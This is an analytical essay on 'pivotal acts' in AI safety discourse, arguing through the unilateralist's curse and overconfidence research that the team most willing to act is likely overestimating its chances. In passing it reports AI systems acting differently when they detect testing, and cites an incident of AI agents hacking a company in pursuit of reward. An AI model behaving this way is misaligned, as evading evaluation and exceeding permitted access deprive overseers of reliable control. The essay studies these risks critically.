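# Overconfidence and self-selection among teams that would attempt a pivotal act with AI

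## What a pivotal act is, and what a team must believe to attempt one

A pivotal act is a single drastic action that a team would take with a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its developers intend. It starts from the worry that one careful developer does not make the world safe if a careless one is six months behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the writer most closely associated with the term, holds that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable AI will have to use it to stop all the other developers. Critics think a team with that plan would itself be dangerous.

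Several teams may one day be able to attempt a pivotal act. The team that goes ahead will tend to be the one most confident in its own AI and judgment. If so, that confidence is weaker evidence that the team is right than it appears to be.

### The term and its best-known example

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later." The long timescale is meant to exclude things that are merely good. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not qualify, because AI developers would carry on exactly as before. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that does not. Changing the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red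 would be pivotal, but raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not, though it would be highly desirable. Arbital's candidates include an AI that runs simulated human researchers at enormous speed, so that they have time to solve alignment, and an AI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising. The entry counts a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as borderline.

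People have not kept to the definition. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong forum post, the Arbital entry dates from 2015, the term spread after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, and most people then picked it up from context. Some now use it for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches competent humans at most cognitive tasks) by a few years or decades. One commenter on the post accepts that a delay can count if somebody has a second plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety. The selection argument concerns only a single drastic action that a team takes with a powerful AI, intending to end the danger from other AI projects permanently or for a long time.

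The word "intends" matters because, on Arbital's definition, an action that goes wrong is not a pivotal act. A team therefore has to decide whether to attempt a pivotal act before anyone knows whether its action will be one.

The standard example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run large AI models. A wiki page, also titled *Pivotal act*, quotes Yudkowsky's 2021 wording: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." He offers this as a stand-in, not a plan. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he writes that he would not want to do it with a powerful AGI, because nanomachines that hunt for chips across an open, complicated environment would be needlessly hard to align. He says the example gives "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that a real pivotal act would take. He adds that every pivotal act he knows of lies outside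 what people will discuss in public, so he uses an example he does not endorse, and outsiders cannot assess whichever act he would favour.

Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act is necessary because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. The leader can only postpone the problem by holding back. A weak, harmless AI would leave the other developers free to continue, and he argues that any AI strong enough to stop them is strong enough to be dangerous itself. The team would therefore have to run a system capable of killing everyone and rely on having built it not to. He thinks nobody is on course to manage this, so the essay is hardly an invitation to try, but in it he does say what a future team should do if it believes it has built one safely.

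### What a team has to believe

Before attempting a pivotal act, a team must believe that its AI is aligned well enough, that the act will work, that the outcome would be worse without the act, and that no better-placed body should make the decision.

An aligned AI does what its developers intend, including in situations they could not test. Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for how aligned the AI must be. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept one that carries out the pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Even so, a team would struggle to know that its AI had cleared this bar. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that training by reward teaches an AI what to do but leaves its reasons largely unknown, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour. They add that frontier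 systems can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. As evidence that AIs already break rules in pursuit of reward, they cite reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI could therefore pass every test and still behave quite differently once the team sets it loose on the world's computers. The team also could not practise the act itself. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. The team would have to judge how the AI will behave in conditions nobody has observed, which leaves a lot of room for competent people to disagree.

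An obedient AI can still fail at the task. Commenters on the GPU example have objected that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, that chip designers would look for ways around whatever the nanomachines targeted, and that the nearest government might arrest the team and take its AI. A team must believe it can answer all of these objections.

The team must also believe that waiting is worse, and people disagree widely about this. One critic replying to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* compares AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of defence and rarely with one heroic intervention. On this view, developers may come to want alignment for commercial reasons, and the world may get through without any single decisive event. A defender of the concept answers that people can't tell from general rules about complex systems when an exception has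 arrived, and that AGI is new enough to be one. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch takes a position between them, wanting a large change of course but objecting to getting all of it from one actor. Nobody can settle this with data. A team's view is largely a forecast about other people's AIs, which it knows less about than its own.

Governments are the obvious alternative to a private team for making this decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states, with the United States and China at the centre, block the creation of superintelligence until they have dealt with the catastrophic risks. A team that thinks such an agreement is achievable has little excuse for acting alone. Having a state carry out the pivotal act itself would solve less, because a government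 has more authority than a company but no better reason to trust the AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a nation that uses advanced AI to gain a decisive military advantage, and warns that this "may be a fundamentally flawed strategy" because the AI will likely have goals of its own.

Three of these beliefs fit together in a rough inequality. Let *a* be the team's probability that its AI is aligned well enough, *s* its probability that the act succeeds if so, and *q* its probability that the world comes through safely without the act. If any failure is fatal, a team that wants to maximise the chance of survival acts when

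*a* × *s* > *q*.

A team with *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.7 puts its chance of success at 42%. It holds back if it gives the world a 50% chance without its help, and goes ahead if it gives the world 30%. So two teams with identical AIs, and identical opinions of them, can part ways purely over how they see everyone else. The team that acts may be too hopeful about itself or too gloomy about its rivals, and quite possibly both. (Whether it has the right to decide is not a probability, and the inequality leaves it out.)

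### The argument from selection

The selection argument goes like this:

1. Several teams are able to attempt a pivotal act, and any of them can do so without the agreement of the rest.
2. Each team estimates how well an attempt would turn out. The estimates differ, and at least part of the difference is error.
3. A team acts if its estimate is high enough, and otherwise holds back.
4. Estimates that clear the bar are therefore more likely to contain an error on the high side than an error on the low side.
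5. Conclusion: the estimate of the team that acts is probably too high.

Suppose five teams have equally good AIs, and each has a true 40% chance of succeeding at a pivotal act. Without the act, the world has a 55% chance of turning out well. The teams honestly estimate their chances of success at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The average estimate is correct, but only the team at 60% sees a reason to act. If it acts, it lowers the world's chance of turning out well from 55% to 40%.

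The distortion in this example is a selection effect. It comes from which team ends up acting, not from wishful thinking, and it would remain even if every team had eliminated every known bias. Bias would add further error. If wishful thinking also raised all five teams' estimates by 10 points, the estimates would run from 30% to 70%, two teams would now clear the bar, and the more confident of them would be wrong by 30 points instead of 20.

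The weakest part of the argument is its claim about error. The five AIs in the example were equally good, but real ones would not be. If estimates differ mainly because some teams have done better work, the most confident team may be the best one, and its confidence needs little correction. The argument is also weaker if only one team is ever able to act. It depends on there being several capable teams and a fair amount of honest error among them. At least the error is easy to believe in, because alignment is hard to test.

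### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence that behave differently. Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance, as when a student believes he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. When researchers ask people questions such as the length of the Nile, and ask for a range that is 90% certain to contain the answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

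For a team with a powerful AI, overestimation would mean believing the AI is better aligned than it is. Overplacement would mean believing it is safer than a rival's when it is not, and overprecision would mean being too certain of either judgment. An overprecise team would struggle to respond to the selection argument because it sees no reason to revise an estimate it is sure of.

An overconfident team need not have all three kinds of overconfidence. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own performance yet wrongly think they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks the pattern reverses. They argue that people have imperfect information about themselves and even poorer information about others, so both guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially the guess about others. Someone who expected to score 5 but scored 2 might guess 3 for herself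 and 4 for the others.

Aligning a powerful AI is presumably very hard. Applied directly, the theory predicts that teams will think too well of their own AI but suspect that their rivals have done better, which would make them less eager to act in their rivals' place. This is perhaps only slightly reassuring, because the pattern depends on how the work seems to have gone compared with expectations. A team whose AI has just passed every test may feel that alignment was easier than it feared, and people rank themselves too high when a task seems easier than they expected.

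### Who has voiced the worry

One reader raised this worry in a reply to *AGI Ruin*, saying that after so much writing about burning all GPUs, someone might actually do it with an AI that was neither aligned nor powerful enough to avoid catastrophic collateral damage. Another participant agreed that this would be very dangerous but thought the decision called for an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased when making it. Under the selection argument, the team that acts can be wrong even if teams are not biased.

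Published research approaches the matter from the side of competition. Rendall and colleagues warn that a contest between countries to reach AGI first could become a race to the bottom on safety. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a formal model in which two rivals race to deploy AGI, the first to deploy takes a prize *V* at a cost *I*, and both suffer a loss *D* if the AI turns out misaligned. Suppose a rival believes that its own AI would be aligned with probability π_self and the other's with the lower probability π_rival. Its gain from going first rather than second is then

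π_self × *V* − *I* + *D* × (π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units and the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the premium adds 20 units to the case for moving first, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. So the developer who fears disaster most and trusts its rival least has the strongest motive to hurry. Both rivals can have this motive at once because each can believe its own AI is safer, though they cannot both be right.

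Tan connects the result to the unilateralist's curse, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Unilateralist's curse* describes as a harmful act becoming more likely as more altruistic agents gain the power to perform it alone. Tan's model is the closest published work to the argument above, but it concerns a race for a prize, not an attempt to stop the race. It also assumes that each side believes it is safer than the others, and does not cover how far a team should revise that belief when it finds that it is the one ready to act. The full argument about pivotal acts appears to be unpublished; the five steps above apply a general result about selection to this case.

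No one can yet check the conclusion directly. No team has attempted a pivotal act, so there is no record of how confident such teams were or how often they were right. All the evidence is indirect and comes from formal models and from people who faced similarly structured decisions with less at stake.

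## How the most optimistic team comes to be the one that acts

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the selection argument a mathematical form. In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, cooling the whole planet. The paper named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises because the nation with the highest estimate of the net benefit determines the outcome for everyone.

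### The model

Suppose that *N* agents can each carry out the same initiative. Its true value to the common good is *V*\*, which is negative if the initiative does harm. No agent knows *V*\*, so each forms an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is *x* or smaller. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

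When *V*\* is negative, an agent wrongly goes ahead only if its error is greater than −*V*\*. It avoids this mistake with probability *F*(−*V*\*), and all *N* agents avoid it with probability *F*(−*V*\*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

Now let *V*\* = −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent correctly holds back 84% of the time. More agents make the harmful act much more likely:

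| Agents | Chance that at least one acts when *V*\* = −1 | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.54 |

(Bostrom and colleagues say the probability passes 50% at four agents, which is true to the nearest whole number.)

The last column shows that the problem comes from selecting the highest estimate. A randomly chosen agent has an average error of zero, but the highest of five estimates is, on average, more than one standard deviation too high, and this error grows as more agents join. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic result about group judgment. The average estimate of a large group tends to be close to the truth, so adding members improves the group's decisions if it acts on the average estimate but worsens them if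 it acts on the highest.

These agents' estimates are unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high, and they all want what is best for everyone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about organisations that campaign on behalf of AI systems whose experiences might matter morally, gives a simpler example. Ten organisations each judge a tricky question correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is only about 35%, so at least one goes ahead with an unwise campaign about two times in three.

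The winner's curse in auctions has the same structure. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, and has probably overestimated what the item is worth. A bidder wants a good deal for herself, while an agent under the unilateralist's curse wants a good outcome for everyone, but good intentions don't make an estimate more accurate.

### Where the model is too gloomy, and where it is not gloomy enough

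Having more agents helps if the act is good. At *V*\* = +1, a single agent wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but five agents almost never all hold back. If the world needs a pivotal act, it is safer with several teams that could carry one out. The curse matters to the extent that attempts are likely to be harmful, and people disagree about how likely that is.

Treating the teams' errors as independent also exaggerates the selection effect. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests. If all five teams made exactly the same error, there would be no selection effect, and the chance of a harmful act would be 16%, the same as for one team. If half of the variance in their errors were shared, the chance would be about 41%, and the average error of the highest estimate would fall from 1.16 to 0.82. Shared error weakens the selection effect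 by making teams wrong together, so when several teams agree that an act would be safe, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

A pivotal act that needed two companies would be much less likely to go ahead by mistake than one a single company could carry out, at least if the second company judged the act independently. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* discusses initiatives that any two members of a group can launch but no single member can. In the five-team case with *V*\* = −1 and independent errors, the chance that two or more teams favour the act is 18%, compared with 58% for one or more.

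A single team can also bring the curse on itself by repeatedly reconsidering. It can reject a pivotal act in March and approve it in April, but once it has melted the world's GPUs, it can't undo the act. If one team makes four assessments with independent errors, it has a 49.9% chance of acting, the same as the chance that at least one of four teams acts when each makes one assessment. In practice, much of the error would carry over from month to month, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a team that keeps reassessing until it approves the act should give that approval little weight.

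### Careless teams act more often

Bostrom and colleagues give every agent equally good judgment. Real teams would differ, and the difference makes things worse.

Suppose four careful teams estimate the value of an act with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a fifth, careless team does so with a standard deviation of 2. The true value is again −1. A careful team has to be wrong by two of its own standard deviations before it acts, which happens 2.3% of the time. The careless team has to be wrong by only half of one, which happens 31% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is

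1 − (0.977)^4 × 0.691 = 37%.

The careless team acts in 84% of those cases and acts alone in 76% of them. If it had been as careful as the other four teams, the chance that anyone acted would have been 11%.

The careless team underestimates the value of an act as often as it overestimates it, but the two errors have different effects. If it wrongly rejects a good act, one of the careful teams will almost certainly carry out the act anyway, whereas its wrongly favoring a bad act is enough for that act to happen. When it acts at *V*\* = −1, it has overestimated the value by 2.3 on average, compared with 1.2 for a careful team that acts.

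The analysis so far assumes that the act has the same value whoever carries it out. The value of a pivotal act would depend on the team, because each team would use its own AI. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that teams that often misjudge whether to act will probably also make mistakes in carrying out the plan. If so, the team most likely to attempt a pivotal act by mistake is also more likely to botch it.

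### Different starting beliefs

Honest disagreement can come from noise, but also from the different beliefs people hold before they see the evidence. Economists call these beliefs priors. Two people with different priors can reason correctly about the same evidence and still disagree.

Two teams whose AIs have passed the same tests can draw different conclusions from the results without either making a mistake in reasoning. If a team started out believing that a system which behaves well under testing is usually aligned, the results should make it much more confident that its AI is aligned, and it is likely to act. A team that started out believing a sufficiently capable AI would behave well under testing whether or not it was aligned should gain little confidence from the same results, and is unlikely to act.

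Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that differing priors make rational people overoptimistic about whatever they choose to do. A person who picks the action he thinks is most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. The same process leads people to believe too often that they will outperform others, because each person thinks the action he chose is better than the ones others chose.

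This mechanism also works within a single team. A team planning a pivotal act has to choose between ways of aligning its AI and ways of stopping its rivals, and it will presumably choose the plan that looks best. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the same effect in charitable giving and other decisions, describes a person choosing between several options whose true value is zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the chosen option usually turns out worse than expected because the person chose it partly because its estimate was too high. In the pivotal-act case, this selection would come before the selection between teams. If five teams each compared four plans with a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of the twenty estimates was positive would be 97%, compared with 58% if each team had one plan. The 97% figure assumes that the errors are independent,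 which is doubtful when all four of a team's plans rely on the same AI. Still, a team that finds one promising plan after considering many has more reason to doubt it than a team that considered only one.

People don't seem to allow for this selection effect. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports four studies in which students and managers were overoptimistic about the options they chose, as one would expect if they had not considered the link between error and choice. A common explanation is that people talk up a decision to feel good about it. On the selection account, the estimate is already too high before the person decides, so a team could avoid rationalising its decision and still be too optimistic.

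Differing priors are harder to deal with than noise. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, a team that learns that four others have held back has evidence that its own estimate is too high. But a team that attributes the disagreement to priors can reply that the other four started with the wrong ones. Van den Steen (2002), in *Skill or Luck?*, found that every member of a group might rationally think they are the best, and that such people will tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck, so a team like this would learn slowly even from its own mistakes.

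More data may not settle the matter either. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, considered people who try to give each piece of information the weight it deserves, but overweight the sources whose precision they overestimate and underweight those whose precision they underestimate. They end up too certain overall, and this overprecision tends to increase as they get more data. A team that overrates its method for reading an AI's internal workings will rely on that method most, and running it another hundred times could make the team more certain but no more accurate.

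### Selection before the decision

By the time several teams are able to attempt a pivotal act, many of the people who would have voted against it may already have dropped out. Bostrom and colleagues point out this problem when they discuss settling such questions by a vote among everyone capable of acting. Some agents are incapable only because they thought the initiative was a bad idea and stopped developing the means to carry it out, so a vote that excludes them is skewed towards going ahead.

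The skew could be severe. Suppose twenty organisations consider building an AI for a pivotal act whose true value is −1. Each makes an early estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and those with negative estimates drop out. On average, about three carry on, with estimates that are 1.5 too high. If they haven't changed their minds when the AI is ready, every team capable of acting would favour acting, and somebody who consulted only those teams would miss the objections of the other seventeen or so.

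This example probably overstates the effect for the companies that exist now. Companies build powerful AI because they expect to make money or advance science, and they can enter the field without any opinion on pivotal acts. The filter would be strongest for an organisation founded to carry one out. Andrew Critch discusses such an organisation in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He reports that the successful AI labs he talked to did not accept the case for forcibly shutting down other projects, but that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously argued for it.

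Critch's objection begins with hiring, because an organisation that plans to shut down everyone else's AI projects needs staff who are willing to take, or at least tolerate, an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Most people who find the plan alarming won't apply. If a new employee disagrees with the official view, colleagues may wonder whether he will defect, so employees with doubts have a reason to keep quiet. If the organisation obtains a powerful technology, Critch expects its staff to feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. That pressure can lower the chance of success that staff consider good enough, even if it doesn't raise their estimate of that chance.

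Critch is making a prediction without data on such organisations. He also expects them to be unhappy places, full of internal distrust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hiring would produce a team of like-minded optimists. Perhaps it would produce optimists at the top and quiet doubters below. Economic theory does give some support to the general point about hiring. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, showed that organisations come to hold shared beliefs, often without intending to, because managers screen applicants, applicants choose where to apply, and the manager directs what everyone learns together. The effect is greatest among senior staff, and in established, thriving firms whose managers hold firm views and whose staff have a lot to decide. A leading AI company with a determined founder fits this description well. Van den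 Steen explains in an earlier working paper that when success depends on making the right decisions, people want colleagues who share their assumptions, because they trust such colleagues to do the right thing.

Hiring for agreement can turn a careful team into a careless one. Suppose each person's estimate has a standard deviation of 2. If sixteen people judge independently and the team acts on their average, the standard deviation of the team's estimate is 2 divided by the square root of 16, or 0.5, as with the careful teams in the earlier example. If a founder forms a view and hires fifteen people because they already share it, the standard deviation of the team's estimate is still 2, even though both teams can truthfully report that sixteen experts support the plan.

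### The optimist and the desperate team

A team that acts has probably overestimated the value of the act, but that doesn't mean it is too optimistic about its AI.

Let *p* be the team's overall chance of success, the product *a* × *s* in the earlier inequality, and let *q* again be the chance that the world comes through safely without the act. A team acts when its estimate of *p* is higher than its estimate of *q*. Here are two teams facing the same facts:

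| | Success if the team acts (*p*) | Good outcome without the act (*q*) | Gap (*p* − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| The optimist's estimate | 80% | 40% | +40 points |
| The desperate team's estimate | 30% | 5% | +25 points |

Both teams go ahead, and each lowers the world's chances from 40% to 30%. The optimistic team is badly wrong about its AI but right about the world's chances if it doesn't act. The desperate team knows exactly how risky its AI is, and if warned against overconfidence, it could honestly reply that it expects to fail seven times out of ten. Its mistake is to think that the world is almost certainly doomed if it doesn't act.

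The desperate team may be closer to how supporters of pivotal acts think. Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for an acceptable AI, which an optimist would be unlikely to do. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suspects that some supporters, and perhaps most, think a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed but that regulation is even less likely to work. Another commenter thinks the biggest crux is whether anyone can persuade institutions such as the UN to act. Critch is more hopeful about *q*. He expects AI companies to develop surprising capabilities before AGI, which they could show to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders could then help to bring in regulation. One reader asks why a leading project with a safe AI couldn't protect people through vaccines, deterrence and help with negotiation, while leaving its rivals alone. If Critch or this reader is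 right, a team that puts *q* at 5% is making a large error, and it can't discover that error by testing its own AI.

How much of the acting team's mistake should we expect to be about *p*, and how much about *q*? With some simplifying assumptions there is an exact answer. Write the team's estimates as *p* + *e* and *q* + *u*, where *e* and *u* are errors. The team overestimates the gap by *g* = *e* − *u*. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their variances are σ²ₚ and σ²_q, then a team that has overestimated the gap by *g* has on average

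- overestimated *p* by *g* × σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²_q), and
- underestimated *q* by *g* × σ²_q / (σ²ₚ + σ²_q).

The mistake divides between the two in proportion to their variances, so most of it falls on whichever quantity is harder to estimate. (Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so normal errors are only an approximation, and a poor one for very large errors.)

Suppose a typical team's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for its own chances and 20 points for the world's. The variances are 100 and 400, so a team that overestimates the gap between the two chances by 25 points has, on average, overestimated its own by 5 points and underestimated the world's by 20. A team knows more about its own AI than about its rivals' AIs or what governments will do, so one might conclude that the teams that act are mainly too pessimistic about the world's chances.

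That conclusion is too quick, because teams probably share many of their errors about the world. They follow the same news and can all misjudge the same governments in the same direction. An error that every team shares can't explain why one team acts and the rest hold back. If 300 of the 400 units of variance in *q* come from shared errors, the variance between teams is 100, the same as for *p*. Compared with its peers, the acting team is then as overoptimistic about itself as it is overpessimistic about the world. Shared pessimism would still make every team more willing to act.

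The errors in *p* and *q* may also be linked. A team that thinks alignment is easy should expect its rivals to manage it too. If this belief raises its estimates of *p* and *q* by 20 points each, the gap between them does not change, so general optimism about AI does not make the team more likely to attempt a pivotal act. The team has to believe that it can solve alignment but others can't, which is a form of overplacement if it is wrong. Tan's saviour premium depends on the same kind of difference.

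### Selection for competence

If the most confident team has in fact built a better AI, then selection for confidence is partly selection for competence.

Suppose the true value of an attempt varies between teams with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and each team's error in estimating that value also has a standard deviation of 1. Among five teams, the highest estimate is 0.64 on average, while the true value of that team's attempt is −0.18 on average. The most confident team is therefore much better than a typical team, but half of its apparent advantage is error, and its attempt would still do slight harm on average. If the errors were half as large, the true value of the most confident team's attempt would average 0.04, making it barely worthwhile. When most of the variation in estimates reflects real differences between teams, the most confident team may be right to act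 even though its estimate is still somewhat too high.

The calculation assumes that a team's competence has no effect on its errors. But a team that understands alignment well might see more ways for its AI to fail, and so estimate a lower chance of success than a team that has hardly studied the problem. In that case, the team with the highest estimate could be one of the worst. Being the first team able to act is also little evidence of care. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so developers who are prepared to ignore safety may get there first. A team gets into a position to act by being good at making AI powerful, and it may not also be good at making AI safe.

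### Teams that act without being mistaken

A team can also go ahead because it wants something different from its peers. Suppose two teams both correctly believe that *p* is 35% and *q* is 40%. One cares only about survival and holds back. The other would also enjoy running the world afterwards, and values a good outcome 20% more if it is in control than if anyone else is. It compares 35% × 1.2 = 42% with 40%, and acts. The fault lies in what this team wants, so lowering its confidence, which is already accurate, would be the wrong correction.

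Fear of losing can have the same effect as love of power. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War preferred death to communism. An official who thinks this way may agree with everyone else about how likely each outcome is, but his *q* is much lower because he counts a world led by his rival as a bad outcome.

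Risk tolerance can affect a team's choice only when there are outcomes between the best and the worst. If the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, cautious and risk-seeking teams should both choose whichever option makes survival more likely. But suppose that holding back leads for certain to a safe but disappointing future, worth 40% as much as the best one, while a pivotal act offers a 35% chance of the best future and a 65% chance of extinction. A cautious team will hold back, but a risk-seeking team with the same beliefs may act. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* predicts more generally that the less risk-averse members of a group will act alone more often, and adds that the most risk-seeking may also carry out their plans less well.

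In practice, it would be difficult to tell teams that want power from the mistaken ones. A team that wants power has good reason to say that it is acting for the common good and that its chances are excellent. It may come to believe this, and it would then have a biased estimate of *p* as well as an ulterior motive.

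## How far the acting team should discount its confidence

A bidder who knows about the winner's curse can protect herself by bidding less than she thinks the item is worth, which economists call bid shading. Bostrom and colleagues explain that she should bid what she would expect the item to be worth if she learned that she had won. A team that could attempt a pivotal act can correct its confidence in the same way, by asking how good it would expect the act to be if it learned that no other team was willing to do it.

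Many optimists don't need to discount their confidence. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, imagines a researcher whose software identifies a promising anti-malaria molecule but flags possible side effects. She should send it on even though she has many competitors, because later stages of drug development exist to catch dangers. Entrepreneurs don't need the discount either, because society gains from their attempts even though most of their ideas fail. The discount matters where nobody will catch the mistake later. Armstrong lists tail risks (small chances of disaster), poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI under all three. Governments regulate AI more than they did in 2016, but there is still no equivalent of a clinical trial for a pivotal act.

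### The decisive case

Suppose five teams could each attempt the same pivotal act, and it would go equally well whoever carried it out. If any of the other four is going to act, the fifth team's choice makes no difference, so it should weigh its evidence on the assumption that all four hold back. They would have been more likely to act if the act were good, so their holding back is evidence against it.

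The team doesn't need to know what the others have decided. It can reason as follows:

1. Start with the probability that the act is good, before looking at any evidence.
2. Update on the team's own evidence.
3. Update again on the supposition that every other team able to act has held back.
4. Act only if the resulting probability is high enough.

An act is "good" here if it leaves the world better off than holding back would. If the other teams' refusals persuade a team that the world's prospects without the act are better than it thought, the team can lose confidence in the act while remaining just as confident in its AI.

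The third step also applies to a team that is ahead of its rivals. Suppose a team is six months ahead and nobody else has had to decide yet. If it holds back and a rival later acts, the act happens anyway, so the leader's choice matters only if every rival would decline. This assumes that a rival would do the job equally well. A leader who expects its rivals to botch the act has a reason to go first, much as in Tan's model of the race to deploy AGI.

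### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a pivotal act is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone investigates. Each team's investigation gives the right answer 75% of the time, the errors are independent, and a team acts if its own result is favourable.

A team with a favourable result has odds of 3 to 1 that the act is good. Another team is three times as likely to decline if the act is bad (75%) as if it is good (25%), so each refusal divides the odds by three:

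| Other teams that looked and declined | Odds that the act is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |

One refusal from an equally informed team cancels out everything the acting team learned from its own investigation. The last figure is also what the five teams would get by pooling their results, with one in favour and four against.

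Few real refusals would be this informative. If the other four teams never looked, or could not have acted whatever they found, their inaction provides no evidence and the acting team should keep its confidence at 75%.

Some teams would decline even with a favourable result, because they don't want to break the law or don't think a private company should make such a decision. Suppose half of the teams with a favourable result would decline for these reasons. A refusal is then only 1.4 times as likely if the act is bad as if it is good, and four refusals lower the team's confidence to 44%. The team still shouldn't dismiss the moral refusals altogether. They give little evidence about whether the AI is aligned, but they do bear on whether the team is the right body to decide, and the team also has to believe that it is before it acts.

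The team should also discount its confidence less if the other four teams shared evidence. If all four relied on one published evaluation, their refusals count as a single refusal, and the team's confidence should be 50%. If they were equally likely to have relied on that evaluation or worked independently, its confidence should be 42%.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how much AI systems' errors overlap by having 28 language models approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Sampling the same model again typically gave a correlation close to 1, so a second opinion from the same model added almost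 no information. Li and Hai also proved that as the correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size performs like a single judge, even under a rule that lets one member approve a proposal alone.

Under Li and Hai's statistical model, if the correlation among all five teams were 0.6, four refusals would lower the acting team's confidence from 75% to about 27%. AI companies judging a pivotal act may be more or less alike than language models checking code. But companies that ask similar models for advice would probably pick up some of the models' shared errors.

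Better private evidence also helps the acting team. If its investigation is 95% accurate and the others' are 75% accurate, four independent refusals leave it with a 19% chance of being right, and it would need to be almost 99% accurate to get back to even odds. A team might have this kind of advantage because it has inside knowledge of its own AI. A rival may also have declined because its own AI did badly in testing, which is weak evidence about the acting team's AI.

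A team that finds itself alone in wanting to act should also doubt its own competence. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that when some actors are less reliable than others, acting alone is evidence of being one of the less reliable ones. Suppose a team thinks it is equally likely to be careful, with 90% accuracy, or careless, with 60%, so its average accuracy is still 75%. If it gets a favourable result and four independent teams with 75% accuracy decline to act, the chance that it is careless rises from 50% to 79%.

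### Raising the bar

Real evidence comes in degrees, and for this case Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an agent's estimate of an initiative's value should be before it acts. They assume that the true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the initiative is as likely to help as to harm. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. All the agents know these distributions and how many agents there are, and they use the same threshold for acting.

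A single agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, the best bar is 0.54, and with four it is 1.

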